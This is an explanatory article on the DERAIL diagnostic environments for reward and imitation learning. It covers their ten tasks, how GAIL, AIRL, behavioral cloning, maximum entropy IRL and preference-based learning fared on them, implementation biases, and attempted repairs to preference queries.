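# DERAIL: small test environments for reward learning and imitation learning

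## How algorithms learn goals from people, and how DERAIL tests them

DERAIL (Diagnostic Environments for Reward And Imitation Learning) is a suite of ten small test environments for algorithms that learn a goal or a behavior from human data. Pedro Freire, Adam Gleave, Sam Toyer and Stuart Russell introduced it in *DERAIL* (2020), which they presented that December at the Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the tasks are part of CHAI's open-source package seals, the *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. The paper's main finding is that results depend so heavily on implementation details that two public versions of one algorithm can behave in opposite ways on the same tiny task. In a case study, the researchers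 also used the tasks to find design flaws in a popular program for learning from preferences and to test fixes quickly.

### Human data in place of a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step in an environment, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and rules for how each action changes the state. (The formal name is a Markov decision process.) A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and those numbers define the task. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, the states and actions it passes through make up a trajectory, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps it may last. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy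 $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the horizon and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight whenever it is below 1. An optimal policy makes $G$ as large as possible.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the reward function. In a board game, the rules supply it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward then has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "the table is clean" in those terms. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the agent will then maximize the approximation, often without doing what the designer wanted.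 Gleave and Toyer note that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function if the robot works from camera images, and most real tasks are far more complex.

People who cannot state a goal can often demonstrate it. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task. Demonstrations suit driving because car makers can collect them cheaply from their customers. They don't work for tasks that people cannot perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. People can still judge that robot's movements, so an algorithm can learn from preference comparisons, in which someone watches two short segments of trajectory and picks the better one. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one or two seconds, contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer, and about an hour of feedback was enough to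 teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

### From data to a policy

Imitation learning means learning a policy from demonstrations. Reward learning infers a reward function from human data and then trains a policy on that function. When the data are demonstrations, it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). DERAIL covers five approaches.

Behavioral cloning (BC) uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action from the state, with each recorded state-action pair as one training example. It needs no interaction with the environment. Its known weakness is compounding error, which Ho and Ermon (2016) describe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. One wrong action leads to a state that the expert seldom visited, where the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too.

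IRL searches for a reward function that explains the expert's behavior, but many reward functions can do so. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, since every policy is then optimal, and less trivial candidates may differ only in states the expert never entered. Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL), the most popular formulation according to Gleave and Toyer, assumes a demonstrator who maximizes return plus a bonus for randomizing between actions, so it can treat the expert's lapses as random mistakes. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy under the current reward and bonus, compares how often that policy and the expert encounter each feature of the environment, and raises the reward for features the expert encountered more often. The older maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) does not separate the randomness of the agent's choices from the randomness of the environment,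 which is harmless only when every action has a certain outcome. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the maximum causal entropy principle to choose among the many rewards that explain the same behavior.

Classic IRL takes a lot of compute because its inner loop repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, learns a policy without first recovering the reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and uses the classifier's output to train the policy to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. With an ideal classifier, this procedure minimizes a standard measure of distance (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between how often the learner and the expert visit each state-action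 pair.

A perfectly trained GAIL classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, since it can no longer tell the two apart, and so no usable reward remains. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the adversarial loop but give the classifier a fixed form. In its simplest version their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

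where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner's own policy gives to the action, which the program already knows. Only $f$ is left to learn, and a reward can be read off from it afterwards. The full version splits $f$ into a reward term and a correction term, and the designer can let the reward term depend on the state alone (a state-only reward) or on the state and the action taken (a state-action reward). The choice matters. A state-action reward may simply pay the agent for copying the expert's action in each state, and Fu and colleagues found such rewards failing once the environment changed. A state-only reward avoids this, but it cannot describe a task in which the action itself decides success.

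The fifth approach, Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences (DRLHP), is the method of Christiano and colleagues. The current policy produces trajectories, a person compares pairs of segments from them, a neural network fits a reward $\hat r$ to all comparisons so far, and the policy trains on $\hat r$. These processes run side by side. The link between rewards and answers is a formula for the probability that the person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$:

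$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of a segment. If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for one segment and 1 for the other, the formula predicts that the person picks the first about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the two sums counts. Adding a constant to the reward of every step therefore changes nothing as long as the segments are equally long, and the comparisons leave the zero point of the reward open. Christiano and colleagues handle this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero. Work on segment comparisons continues, and *SP3O* (2026) drops the learned reward altogether and updates the policy from the comparisons.

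### Why test on small tasks

Researchers have mostly evaluated these methods in complex environments such as simulated walking robots. Freire and his co-authors agree that realism is valuable, but argue that these benchmarks are slow and unreliable and cannot isolate failures.

There is good evidence that training is unreliable even for agents that see the true reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Changing the code had larger effects. Three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. With PPO,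 another common algorithm, a larger policy network cut the return on a hopping robot from 2,790 to 61. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's group reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Even a stable result may be hard to interpret. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) benchmarked their own AIRL code on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. It obtained a return of −110, compared with 2,408 for the expert and −356 for random actions. Fu and colleagues had reported success with AIRL on a custom version of Ant. The difference between the robots may fully explain the poor result, but a bug or an unsuitable setting could have produced the same return.

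Software engineers face a similar difficulty with large programs, so they write unit tests, each of which runs one small part of the program on an input whose correct output is known. When a test fails, the programmer knows where to look. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019), from DeepMind, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Each experiment is meant to target one issue, remove confounding factors, challenge the agent, show how performance scales, and give results within 30 minutes on a standard processor.

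In one of their tests, the agent sees a single bit at the start of an episode and has to report it $N$ steps later. An agent with a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) did well up to $N = 30$ and no better than chance beyond that. The cause was easy to find because the agent's training procedure passed error signals back through exactly 30 steps, a limit that a video game score would hardly have revealed.

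The Behaviour Suite gives agents their rewards, so it cannot test whether an algorithm infers the right goal. DERAIL tests this, and its authors believed it was the first diagnostic suite for reward and imitation learning. They designed its tasks around three criteria. Isolation means each task tests one ability, so a low score points to a specific weakness. Parsimony means each task is as simple as that ability allows, which keeps runs fast and lets many kinds of algorithm be tested. Coverage means the tasks together test a broad range of abilities. The resulting tasks are very small. RiskyPath has four states, and LargestSum ends after one action.

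| Task | Ability it tests | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Telling a good choice from a lucky outcome | 5 |
| EarlyTerm+ | Keeping an episode going when every step earns reward | 10 |
| EarlyTerm- | Ending an episode early when every step costs reward | 10 |
| NoisyObs | Ignoring irrelevant random numbers in the observation | 15 |
| Branching | Exploring until a long run of correct actions reaches the goal | 10 |
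| Parabola | Choosing actions from a continuous range | 20 |
| LargestSum | Coping with many input numbers at once | 1 |
| InitShift | Acting well from a starting state absent from the demonstrations | 2 |
| ProcGoal | Generalizing to new starting points and goals | 30 |
| Sort | Learning a procedure of several steps, here sorting a list by swaps | 8 |

### The experiment

Freire, Gleave, Toyer and Russell ran every algorithm with 15 seeds, for 500,000 timesteps each. They rescaled the returns so that a policy taking random actions scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

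$$\text{score} = \frac{G(\pi) - G(\text{random})}{G(\text{expert}) - G(\text{random})}$$

A negative score means that the algorithm learned a policy worse than acting at random. For tasks with discrete states, DERAIL computes each learned policy's expected return exactly, which removes a source of noise that larger benchmarks cannot avoid. For the other tasks, it averages returns over 1,000 episodes. Poor policies can score below −3 on EarlyTerm-, so DERAIL cuts off scores for that task at −1 to keep the scale comparable.

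PPO served as the baseline and was trained on the true reward, which the other algorithms did not have. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which improves a policy in small steps by removing the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. When PPO also performs poorly on a task, a reward-learning method's low score may come from the task's difficulty rather than a badly inferred reward.

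DERAIL compares more than one public implementation of several algorithms, and suffixes mark the origin of the code. IM stands for an early version of the imitation library that Gleave and colleagues later described. FU stands for code published in 2018 by Justin Fu, the first author of AIRL, and SB for Stable Baselines, a widely used reinforcement learning library. SA and SO stand for state-action and state-only rewards, so AIRL_IM_SO is the imitation library's AIRL with a reward that depends only on the state. GAIL appears in all three implementations, AIRL in two and DRLHP in one, with both kinds of reward. MCE IRL and MaxEnt IRL ran only on tasks with discrete states and actions and a fixed episode length, because these implementations work with tables.

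DERAIL adapted some of the code slightly, did no tuning, and left most settings at their defaults. This is a reasonable way to find out what a researcher gets by downloading a program and running it, but a weaker basis for ranking the algorithms themselves, because changing a single setting greatly affected the returns in Henderson's experiments.

An optimal policy generated the demonstrations, and no human supplied any of the data. Each algorithm received as many expert timesteps as it had training timesteps. On InitShift, where an episode lasts two steps, that amounts to 250,000 demonstrations. By comparison, one of Ho and Ermon's settings used only four demonstrations of about 50 steps each. A lack of expert data is therefore unlikely to explain a failure on DERAIL, although the data may still miss the states that matter.

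The preferences were equally free of errors, because the true reward determined which of two segments from DRLHP's own policy was better. Christiano and colleagues had also used synthetic preferences, but they collected judgments from real people too, and their model allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. DERAIL's preferences include no random answers, so the tests show whether an algorithm learns the right thing from correct data, but not how well it handles careless or inconsistent people.

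## Where learning from demonstrations fails

### RiskyPath: choosing a lucky outcome

RiskyPath exposes a mathematical flaw in MaxEnt IRL, the older of the two maximum entropy methods. The task has four states: a start $s_0$, a halfway point $s_1$, a goal $s_2$ that pays 1 per step, and a trap $s_3$ that pays −100 per step. The start and the halfway point pay nothing, and an agent that enters the goal or the trap stays there. From the start, a safe action leads to the halfway point, and the agent can go on to the goal from there. A risky action leads straight to the goal half the time and into the trap the other half. (The appendix of *DERAIL* lists the outcomes of the risky action as $s_1$ and $s_2$, which would remove the danger. The main text and the diagram show $s_2$ and $s_3$.)

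An episode lasts five steps, so the return is the sum of the rewards of five visited states.

| Path | States visited | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_2, s_2$ | 3 |
| Shortcut, lucky | $s_0, s_2, s_2, s_2, s_2$ | 4 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | $s_0, s_3, s_3, s_3, s_3$ | −400 |

The shortcut is worth (4 − 400)/2 = −198 on average, against a certain 3 for the safe route.

MaxEnt IRL goes wrong here because it scores whole trajectories. It assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

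$$p(\tau) \propto \exp R(\tau)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return. Since exp 4 is about 2.7 times exp 3, the lucky shortcut should turn up 2.7 times as often as the safe route, and the unlucky one practically never. No demonstrator could behave like this, because anyone who takes the shortcut lands in the trap half the time. The formula treats the result of a coin flip as something the demonstrator can choose.

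Gleave and Toyer show that multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random events is not enough to repair the formula. The weight of the lucky shortcut becomes ½ exp 4 = exp(4 − log 2) ≈ 27.3, compared with 20.1 for the safe route. The coin flip has the same effect on the weight as lowering the return by log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is less than the 1 the shortcut gains. Among the three paths in the table, the model gives the lucky shortcut 58% of the probability, although even a demonstrator who always tried the shortcut would be lucky only half the time. The real expert always takes the safe route. The true reward therefore explains the demonstrations badly under this model, which can lead the algorithm to settle on a different one.

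Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL) scores each action using only what the agent knows when it acts. At the start, the agent does not know how the coin will land, so the risky action is worth the average of both outcomes. The method's bonus for randomizing between two actions is at most 0.69 per step, far too little to close a gap of 201. Under the true reward, the model therefore predicts the safe route almost every time, and this is the route the expert takes.

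MaxEnt IRL is biased toward actions with unpredictable results because it counts the environment's randomness as part of the entropy it maximizes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution a "bonus entropy" and explains that the causal version of MaxEnt IRL removes it.

MaxEnt IRL obtained a low return on RiskyPath and MCE IRL did well, in agreement with the theory. The task is a simplified version of an example in Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis on maximum causal entropy, so the flaw was already known and the result mainly confirms that the task detects it. The adversarial methods also avoided the problem, which *DERAIL* attributes to their judging single state-action pairs instead of trajectories. This does not guarantee that they learn the right reward when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the key theoretical results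 about AIRL hold only in deterministic environments.

### EarlyTerm: a reward with the wrong sign

The two EarlyTerm tasks test for a flaw that often comes from the implementation. Both have three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two, and from the second it can also move to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns +1, so the best policy avoids the third state for all ten steps. In EarlyTerm- every step earns −1, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can, after two steps.

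If an algorithm learns a reward that has the same value $c$ everywhere, an agent that stays collects $10c$ and one that leaves as soon as it can collects $2c$, because the program adds no reward after the episode ends. Staying is therefore better whenever $c$ is positive, and leaving is better whenever it is negative, regardless of what the demonstrations show. A reward of 0.01 everywhere produces a perfect score on EarlyTerm+, and a reward of −0.01 everywhere produces one on EarlyTerm-, so a high score on one task means little unless the algorithm also does well on the other.

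Getting the sign wrong lowers the score much more on EarlyTerm- than on EarlyTerm+. An agent that acts at random lasts 3.875 steps on average, so an agent that never leaves EarlyTerm- scores (−10 + 3.875)/(−2 + 3.875) ≈ −3.3 before DERAIL's cutoff. An agent that leaves EarlyTerm+ at the first opportunity scores about −0.3.

GAIL commonly uses the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon defined $D$ as the probability that it came from the learner, but their reward is the same.) This reward is always positive, because $1-D$ lies between 0 and 1 and so has a negative logarithm. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compared this formula with two others in common use. The third formula below is AIRL's.

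| Reward | At $D$ = 0.01 | At $D$ = 0.5 | At $D$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| $\log D$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |

All three formulas give higher rewards to state-action pairs that look like the expert's, but they differ in whether they encourage the agent to end an episode or continue it. Most implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. The agent therefore does better by continuing under $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and by ending the episode under $\log D$, which is always negative. AIRL's formula can take either sign, but at the start of training the classifier easily recognizes the learner's behavior, so most rewards are negative and the learner often ends episodes early to avoid them.

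Better training of the classifier doesn't necessarily help, as a three-state example by Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrates. (DERAIL adapted the EarlyTerm tasks from it.) The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A learner makes a detour: it reaches the second state, goes back to the first, and repeats the route before finishing. An ideal classifier assigns these values:

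- The move from the first state to the second gets $D$ = 1/2, because it makes up half of the steps in both paths.
- The final move gets $D$ = 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's.
- The move back gets $D$ = 0, because the expert never makes it.

With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.69 + 1.09 = 1.78. The detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.68 + 1.07 = 2.44. The move back earns no reward, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first move twice.

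The bias can also make a method seem to work when it has learned nothing from the demonstrations. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and an episode ends when it falls over. Kostrikov's team trained a policy for it with an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every pair, which amounts to a constant reward of 0.69. The policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioral cloning, although it used no demonstrations. The same reward formula failed completely on simulated robot-arm tasks that required speed, even with 600 human demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses the bias by treating the end of an episode as a separate state that the classifier also scores, so the learned reward can encourage or discourage finishing. With this change and a more data-efficient training method, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate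 the people.

In DERAIL's experiments, GAIL_IM and GAIL_SB matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm-. GAIL_FU did the reverse. This is the clearest case of implementations of one algorithm behaving in opposite ways, and it happens because their rewards are biased in opposite directions. The current code of imitation, the library behind GAIL_IM, uses the positive reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is consistent with its scores. GAIL_FU's scores point to a negative bias, which a reward of $\log D$ could produce.

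Someone who compared these programs on Hopper could easily conclude that GAIL_FU imitates badly, when the difference was the sign of its reward. The documentation of the `imitation` library now warns that episodes of varying length leak information about the reward and can seriously confound evaluation. Researchers are still studying which reward formula to use. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) started from four known formulas, one always positive and another always negative, and used a language model to combine and modify them in search of one that trains more stably.

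### The split in behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning (BC) does not learn a reward, so it cannot have a termination bias of this kind. Five other tasks test basic abilities and generalization, and BC did well on three of them and failed on two.

In NoisyObs, the agent starts in a random corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach the center and stay there. It sees its two coordinates along with 20 irrelevant random numbers that change at every step. In LargestSum, the agent sees 50 random numbers between 0 and 1 and has to choose the half with the larger sum. In ProcGoal, the agent walks to a goal ten squares away on a very large grid, and its penalty at each step equals the remaining distance. In Parabola, the agent follows a randomly chosen curve $Ax^2 + Bx + C$. It moves 0.05 to the right at every step and chooses how far to move up or down, and its penalty is the squared distance from the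 curve. In Sort, the agent puts four random numbers in order by swapping two at a time, and its reward depends on how many are in the correct place.

| Task | What the agent sees | Steps | BC's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | 2 coordinates, 20 random numbers | 15 | Near expert |
| LargestSum | 50 random numbers | 1 | Expert level |
| ProcGoal | 4 coordinates | 30 | Expert level |
| Parabola | 2 coordinates, 3 coefficients | 20 | Near random |
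| Sort | 4 random numbers | 8 | Near random |

BC's returns varied little across seeds, so a few unlucky runs did not cause this split. *DERAIL* conjectures that BC handles unfamiliar states worse than reward learning does, because methods that learn a reward have a built-in tendency toward goal-directed behavior.

The ProcGoal results count against this explanation. The agent can start on any of 20,201 squares, and the goal can be on any of 40 squares around it, which gives about 808,000 starting situations. The expert data amounted to roughly 16,700 demonstrations of 30 steps each, so it covered about 2% of these situations. BC still matched the expert, while most other algorithms did worse and varied a lot between seeds. BC also matched the expert in LargestSum, where practically every input is new.

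The appendix of *DERAIL* offers a narrower conjecture, that BC does badly when a task has continuous observations and requires both generalization and a series of decisions. This fits all five tasks. LargestSum has continuous inputs but only one decision, ProcGoal has many decisions but whole-number coordinates, and NoisyObs has noisy observations but only 25 squares. Still, two failures and three successes are limited evidence, so other explanations are worth considering.

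Compounding error could explain the failure on Parabola. The expert starts on the curve and never leaves it, so the demonstrations contain no example of how to get back. An error in height also carries over to every later step unless the policy corrects it. A wrong move in ProcGoal does less harm, since it usually leads to another position close to the goal, much like thousands of others in the data. Compounding error doesn't explain the failure on Sort. A wrong swap produces another list of four random numbers that could also have been a starting list, so the demonstrations cover it as well as any other.

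BC earned no reward on Sort, perhaps simply because most of its training data shows lists that are already in order. Three swaps are enough to sort any list of four, and an episode lasts eight steps, so an optimal expert spends at least five steps looking at a sorted list. The right action there is to change nothing, which the rules allow by swapping a number with itself. A model that had mainly learned to leave lists alone would agree with most of the training data but earn almost no reward.

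BC's poor result on Parabola may also be due to its settings or code, because DERAIL used mostly default values and tested only one BC program, from Stable Baselines. The Stable Baselines version of GAIL also did badly on Parabola. The correct move is a simple function of the position and the coefficients, so half a million examples should be plenty to learn it. Testing a second BC program or a few different learning rates would help show whether the problem is in the method or in this code.

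The large number of demonstrations makes BC's failures more striking, but it also makes BC look stronger where it succeeds. In their robot experiments, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, as Ho and Ermon had done, because BC is competitive with GAIL when it gets complete trajectories. Chirra and colleagues also describe BC as struggling when data are scarce. BC's near-expert return on NoisyObs came from over 33,000 demonstrations, and it might not do as well with only four.

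### Gaps between programs for the same algorithm

Among the adversarial methods, GAIL_SB scored well below GAIL_IM and GAIL_FU on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. AIRL_IM came close to the expert on Parabola, where AIRL_FU did worse than random. The version of AIRL_IM with a state-action reward had high returns on most tasks and varied less between seeds than most algorithms.

On LargestSum, most algorithms fell short of the expert. AIRL with a state-only reward could not learn the task, because the episode ends after one action and a reward that ignores the action gives the same value to right and wrong answers. On Sort, the true reward depends only on the order of the list, but AIRL_IM surprisingly did better with a state-action reward than with a state-only one. This is probably because a state-action reward can directly reward the correct swap, so the policy has less planning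 to do. Sort is also a hard task in itself, since even the PPO baseline did not reach the expert's level with every seed.

The sign of a formula explains the difference between programs on EarlyTerm, but the AIRL gap on Parabola is still unexplained. AIRL_FU can't be broken in general, because it beat AIRL_IM with a state-action reward on ProcGoal. Parabola is the only task in the suite with continuous actions, so the problem may lie in how AIRL_FU handles them. However, Fu and colleagues used AIRL successfully on simulated robots, which also take continuous actions. The cause may be a default setting that suits robots but not a task in which the correct move is never larger than 0.15.

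## Where learning from preference comparisons fails, and an attempted repair

The two remaining tasks are InitShift and Branching. DRLHP is the only method that succeeds on InitShift without seeing the true reward. It often fails to find the goal on Branching, though most methods that learn from demonstrations do well there.

### InitShift: demonstrations from the wrong branch

InitShift is a tree with seven states. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$, which is 0 or 1, and moves to state $2s + 1 + a$. The root, state 0, leads to states 1 and 2, and these lead to four leaves, which are the only states with a reward.

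| Leaf | Actions from the root | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, then 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0, then 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1, then 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 1, then 1 | +2 |

The expert starts at the root and takes action 1 twice to reach leaf 6. The learner starts in state 1, so it can reach only leaves 3 and 4, and its best choice is action 0. All 250,000 demonstrations follow the same path from 0 to 2 to 6, so they give no information about leaves 3 and 4.

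Methods with a state-only reward (MCE IRL, MaxEnt IRL and one version of AIRL) scored close to random. The data doesn't distinguish the two leaves, so the choice between them depends on the reward's random initial values. Methods that learned a state-action reward from demonstrations did worse than random. *DERAIL* explains that the expert always takes action 1, so these rewards tend to favor action 1 everywhere. From state 1, a random agent averages 0, and an agent that always takes action 1 gets −1.

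This result depends on where the designers placed the rewards. If leaves 3 and 4 were swapped, preferring action 1 would earn the highest possible return, and the methods would look excellent without having learned anything more. No algorithm could work out the right action from these demonstrations, so the task mainly shows a limit of the data.

DRLHP avoids this problem because it compares episodes that the learner itself produced. Some end at leaf 3 and others at leaf 4, and comparing one of each is enough to show which leaf is better.

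### Branching: finding the goal first

In Branching, the agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A wrong choice leads to a dead end, and only the end of the correct path gives a reward. An agent that acts at random reaches the end on average once in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 episodes. DERAIL's 500,000 timesteps allow 50,000 full episodes, so random play would reach the end about 49 times.

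Even those successes are hard to learn from. Two episodes that both miss the goal have the same return, so comparing them gives DRLHP no information. If each query (a pair of segments to compare) consisted of two random episodes, only about one query in 512 would contain a success and a failure. *DERAIL* notes that DRLHP has to find the goal several times before its reward changes significantly. DRLHP's returns were lower than those of the algorithms that learn from demonstrations, which are given the whole path from the start.

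Demonstrations make Branching easier than it looks, because the correct choice is action 1 at every step. A bias toward action 1 solves Branching perfectly, although the same bias makes state-action methods fail on InitShift. A high score on Branching therefore doesn't show that a method has learned where the goal is.

### A feedback loop between policy and queries

DRLHP's average return across the suite was reasonable, but returns varied widely between seeds, with some runs matching the expert and others little better than random. On Sort, however, DRLHP with a state-only reward varied little and had the highest return of any method that learns from human data. It also beat DRLHP with a state-action reward, whereas AIRL did better with a state-action reward.

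DERAIL attributes the variation to a lack of diversity in the queries. The policy trains on the current reward estimate, and the queries come from that policy's behavior. Suppose the policy often visits a state with a true reward of 0.5, which the reward network has learned. By chance, the policy then enters a new state with a true reward of 1. The network has no data about this state, so its prediction is arbitrary, say 0.1. Training steers the policy back to the familiar state, so the new one stops appearing in the queries and its estimate stays at 0.1.

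Training tends to correct overestimated rewards, so the errors that persist are mainly underestimates. If the network predicted a reward of 2 for a bad state, the policy would go there, the state would appear in queries, and the comparisons would lower the estimate.

The researchers varied the number of irrelevant random numbers in NoisyObs from 5 to 500. They ran DRLHP with a state-action reward on a 7 × 7 grid, using 24 seeds and 3 million timesteps per run. More noise reduced the best return and the spread between seeds, so the average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5, where the runs varied widely, or with 500, where even the best runs had low returns.

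DERAIL conjectures that noise keeps the policy's behavior varied, which stabilizes training, but also makes the true reward harder to recover. The evidence is indirect. The noise doesn't move the agent, so it can diversify the queries only by making the policy act more erratically. It also changes what both the policy and the reward network have to learn. A direct test would have measured how many different states the queries covered.

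### A separate fault on EarlyTerm

DRLHP's results on the two EarlyTerm tasks also varied extremely, but for a different reason. DRLHP compares segments of equal length, and every step of an EarlyTerm task gives the same reward, so any two segments have equal totals. The comparisons therefore contain no information, and the agent is left with the reward network's initial output, which may have the right sign by luck.

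Comparing whole episodes would fix this, but more exploration would not. On EarlyTerm-, a two-step episode has a return of -2 and a ten-step episode has a return of -10, so a comparison would favor the shorter one. The later preference-comparison code in the imitation library avoids the problem instead: by default, it stops with an error when episodes differ in length. If the user overrides this check, the standard sampler still ignores every episode shorter than the chosen segment length.

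### Three repairs

The researchers tried three small changes to the state-action version of DRLHP, all meant to make the queries more varied.

DRLHP_SLOW lowers the policy's learning rate, so the policy takes longer to settle on the actions with the highest predicted reward. DRLHP_GREEDY does not change the policy's training, but makes the policy act at random 10% of the time when it generates trajectories for comparison ($\epsilon$-greedy with $\epsilon$ = 0.1).

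DRLHP_BONUS gives the policy extra reward for novelty, using random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output. The second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar inputs, serves as the bonus. DRLHP_BONUS trains the second network only on trajectories that the program has submitted for comparison, so the bonus stays high for behavior that is rare in the queries, even if the policy has done it many times in training.

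| Variant | Gains over the original | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| DRLHP_SLOW | NoisyObs, and modestly on Branching | None reported |
| DRLHP_GREEDY | NoisyObs, Branching, LargestSum | None, with similar or higher returns on every task |
| DRLHP_BONUS | NoisyObs, Branching, LargestSum | Poor returns on Parabola and ProcGoal |

Random actions help most when the policy is already close to a solution. A policy for Branching that has settled on nine correct choices and one wrong one never reaches the goal without them. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, it takes the other option 5% of the time at each choice, so it reaches the goal in about 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 3% of the episodes it submits for comparison. A policy with five wrong choices would succeed about once in four million episodes. The change makes it harder for a policy to get stuck near the goal, but it isn't a general method for finding distant goals.

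The gains on Branching and NoisyObs fit the feedback-loop explanation. The gain on LargestSum is harder to explain this way, because its episodes end after one action and leave no path to discover. The researchers think more balanced labels probably helped there. They also conjecture that DRLHP_BONUS explored too much on Parabola and ProcGoal because those tasks have so many states. This is plausible, since an agent that keeps meeting new states keeps collecting the bonus, but they did not measure how much of either task the agent explored.

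The experiment measured returns, so the proposed mechanism remains a conjecture. Slowing down the policy, for example, also lets the reward network learn from more comparisons before the policy settles on a behavior, which could help even if the queries were no more varied. The researchers also tested the repairs only on the suite whose results had prompted them. This is a sensible way to screen ideas with little computation, but it can't show that DRLHP_GREEDY would be the best choice on a larger task.

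The imitation library later added a similar option, which lets users generate a chosen fraction of the trajectories partly at random. The default fraction is zero, but the example in the library's *Preference Comparisons* guide sets it to 5%. The library also collects a tenth of all comparisons before the policy starts training, to help avoid "irreversibly learning a bad policy from an untrained reward".

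### Pre-training, and a case against exploration

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed poor queries at the start of training. A new policy acts at random, so it covers few states, and its movements are hard for a person to judge. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 timesteps before anyone gives feedback. During this phase the agent's reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

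where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. States far from earlier experience pay more, so the agent spreads out.

On a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 simulated preferences and ten runs, pre-training made PEBBLE learn faster and reach a higher final return. Lee and colleagues also added pre-training to their own PPO-based version of DRLHP, and its results improved on the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. These results, from tasks far larger than DERAIL's, support the view that DRLHP suffers from narrow queries. However, pre-training happens only at the beginning, so it doesn't stop the policy from narrowing later, when the feedback loop would set in.

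Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found that popular ways of choosing informative queries often picked behavior the current policy no longer produced, so the answers did little to improve it. Their method, QPA, asks only about recent behavior. It beat PEBBLE on all six simulated walking and running tasks tested. When they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's entire history instead, performance fell.

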